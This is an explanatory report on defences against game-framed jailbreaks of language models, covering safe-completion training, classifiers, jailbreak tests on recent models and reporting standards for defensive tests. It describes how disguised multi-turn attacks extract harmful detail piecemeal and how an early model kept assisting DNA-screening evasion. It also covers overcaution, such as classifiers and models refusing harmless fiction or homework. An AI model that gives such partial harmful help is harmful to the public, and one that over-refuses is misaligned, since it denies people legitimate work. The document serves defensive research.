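OpenAI's safe completion method is the most direct response to a fictional disguise. It trains the model with a reward equal to the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, regardless of the points in the game or the user's apparent purpose. For example, if a dramatic scene with no usable instructions gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.8. A refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.5, and a full confession that includes the instructions would get 0. The model can therefore learn to write the scene and leave out the instructions.

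Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was safer than o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was also much more helpful. When GPT-5 failed, its answers tended to be less harmful, because the training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. An attack success rate may not show this improvement, since it can count a mildly harmful answer and a very dangerous one equally.

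The improvement seems to have continued. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. It matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

A partly helpful answer can still be dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test in which testers asked the model for help evading DNA order screening. An early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio judged this less risky than full compliance, but warned that the same assistance could work with a harmful sequence. A fictional confession could pose a similar risk if the names were invented but the method was real.

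Answers that are individually safe can also add up to something harmful. GTA's attacker agent keeps asking for more, and most of the attack's failures on models other than Claude were answers with too little detail. A model that provides a little detail in each round could therefore eventually provide all of it. OpenAI now tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra improved on all of these tests. OpenAI also repeats the tests with a system called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

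*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It makes refusals more useful by adding explanations and safe alternatives, but doesn't change when the model refuses. This avoids the problem of partial help, but it would offer little protection against GTA, which works by preventing the refusal.

### Classifiers outside the conversation

Many providers also run classifiers, separate models that check the user's input, the output or both. A classifier should be less vulnerable to the incentive, the role-play and the distraction because it earns no points, plays no character and writes no dialogue. Mismatched generalisation can still affect it if its training data contained few games or stories.

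*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained input and output classifiers using a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, in this case for chemical weapons. The researchers then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on ordinary conversations below set limits. The classifiers worked against a range of jailbreaks absent from their training data, including new strategies. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

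Even a rate this low would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations. If 100 of those conversations were real attacks and the classifiers caught them all, they would block 37 harmless conversations for every attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three later ones. The first change replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This should help with game framing, because a prisoner's dialogue can look like ordinary fiction when it is evaluated without the question that prompted it.

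Anthropic's production system has two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks the conversation first. A second stage then combines the probe with an external exchange classifier. Running the second stage only when needed can greatly reduce compute. If the probe uses 1 unit of compute, the second stage uses 50, and 5% of conversations need it, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units instead of 50.

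The researchers measured robustness by how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand queries and how many hours each one took to find. They counted only queries from testers whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, so that people who were barely attacking did not make the system look stronger. The two-stage production system was the most robust of the four by these measures, and the cheapest to run.

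A probe is well suited to jailbreaks in which the model internally represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, a pattern Zhao and colleagues found in their experiments. The probe would have a weaker signal to detect if the disguise also suppressed that representation, as the code attack did in *HARC*.

Specialised classifiers like these cover only some kinds of harm. AdvBench also contains requests for hate speech and misinformation, and a classifier trained on rules about chemical weapons is unlikely to stop a request for an abusive message framed as a game. For such requests, the model's own training may be the main protection.

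False alarms also remain a problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, explains that they are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has classifiers added. Anthropic gave these classifiers a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking abilities, and says they will continue to block some harmless uses. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

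Several layers of safeguards can work much better than one. If a model gives harmful answers to 99% of game-framed requests and a classifier misses 2% of those answers, about 2% of attempts succeed. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success. But the attempts may not be independent, since an attacker can learn from each block. A provider can also learn from blocked attempts, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk.

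### Jailbreak tests on recent models

Government testers have found that safeguards are improving but still fail against skilled attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies describes a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

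These figures are for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests and can support a long harmful project. An attacker may need far less time to get a single harmful answer. Automation could reduce the effort further. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the failures were independent, an attacker who tried five such prompts on Astra would have about a 36% chance of at least one success.

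Comparing a new model with earlier ones on fixed jailbreak prompts can exaggerate progress. Attacker models wrote the main set of fixed prompts in the GPT-6 Astra system card specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would do badly on them even if the new one were no more robust in general. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

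OpenAI's multi-turn tests are closer to GTA. The attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too, although the attackers were quite different from the ones in its training. That is good evidence that its robustness extends to new attacks, and perhaps to games. All of these jailbreak tests were run on the model without the classifiers that an ordinary user would also face.

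Resistance to jailbreaks can get worse from one model version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the system card that OpenAI found such a decline and adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz says that this solved only part of the problem.

SecureBio found a more dramatic failure before the release. It gave several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra the same requests about evading DNA screening.

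| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| First version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra had refused every request with its classifiers off, so the 2.1% refusal rate was a sharp decline. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, eleven days before the release. The classifiers would have protected ordinary users throughout. The update restored the model's own refusals on this test to 100%, but OpenAI knew by then what the model had failed at, so this result is weaker evidence of how it handles other requests.

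Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its Claude model Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and people can disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

### Models that anyone can download

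Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can train the model to refuse, but cannot force users to run a classifier beside it. Nor can the developer limit the number of attempts, close an abusive account or update copies already downloaded. All of the protection therefore has to come from training, which users can also undo. *HARC* demonstrates this with its own method.

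A company that offers an open-weight model through a website can add all the usual safeguards. The same model may therefore be well protected on one service and unprotected on another, and test results for the website do not apply to the downloaded copy. In 2025, Sun and colleagues measured how well training worked in popular downloadable models without additional defences, which is how many people use them.

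Game framing may matter less for models with downloadable weights than its success rates suggest, because someone with some technical skill can remove the refusals directly instead of prompting the model to play a prisoner. The attack is more useful to people without those skills and to anyone using a model whose weights are private.

### What a defensive test should report

A test of whether a model resists game framing should report at least the following:

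- The exact version of the model and the date. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra went from 2.1% to 100% within weeks, under the same product name.
- Which safeguards were on. Results for the model alone and for the full system answer different questions, and a good test gives both.
- How many attempts and rounds the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt. The success rate should appear for one attempt and for larger numbers.
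- How the testers chose the prompts. In its GPT-5.2 tests, OpenAI removed examples that all of its models had consistently handled safely, which makes a test more informative but lowers the scores.
- How often the judge agrees with people, measured on game dialogues and not just on ordinary answers.
- Results for matched controls, including the direct request, the same story without points and the same story with points for silence.
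- How often the system refuses harmless requests in the same format, such as a homework question on the Prisoner's Dilemma or an interrogation scene for a crime novel.

The harmless requests show what the system is reacting to. Suppose a model gives these results:

| Share refused | Direct request | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless | 1% | 85% |

The model refuses 90% of harmful games but also 85% of harmless ones, so it has mostly learned to refuse games and barely distinguishes harmful games from harmless ones. An attacker could get around it by using a different kind of story, and students and novelists would still be refused.

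The harmless set also has to be large enough. If a system refuses none of 50 harmless games, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless games with no refusals.
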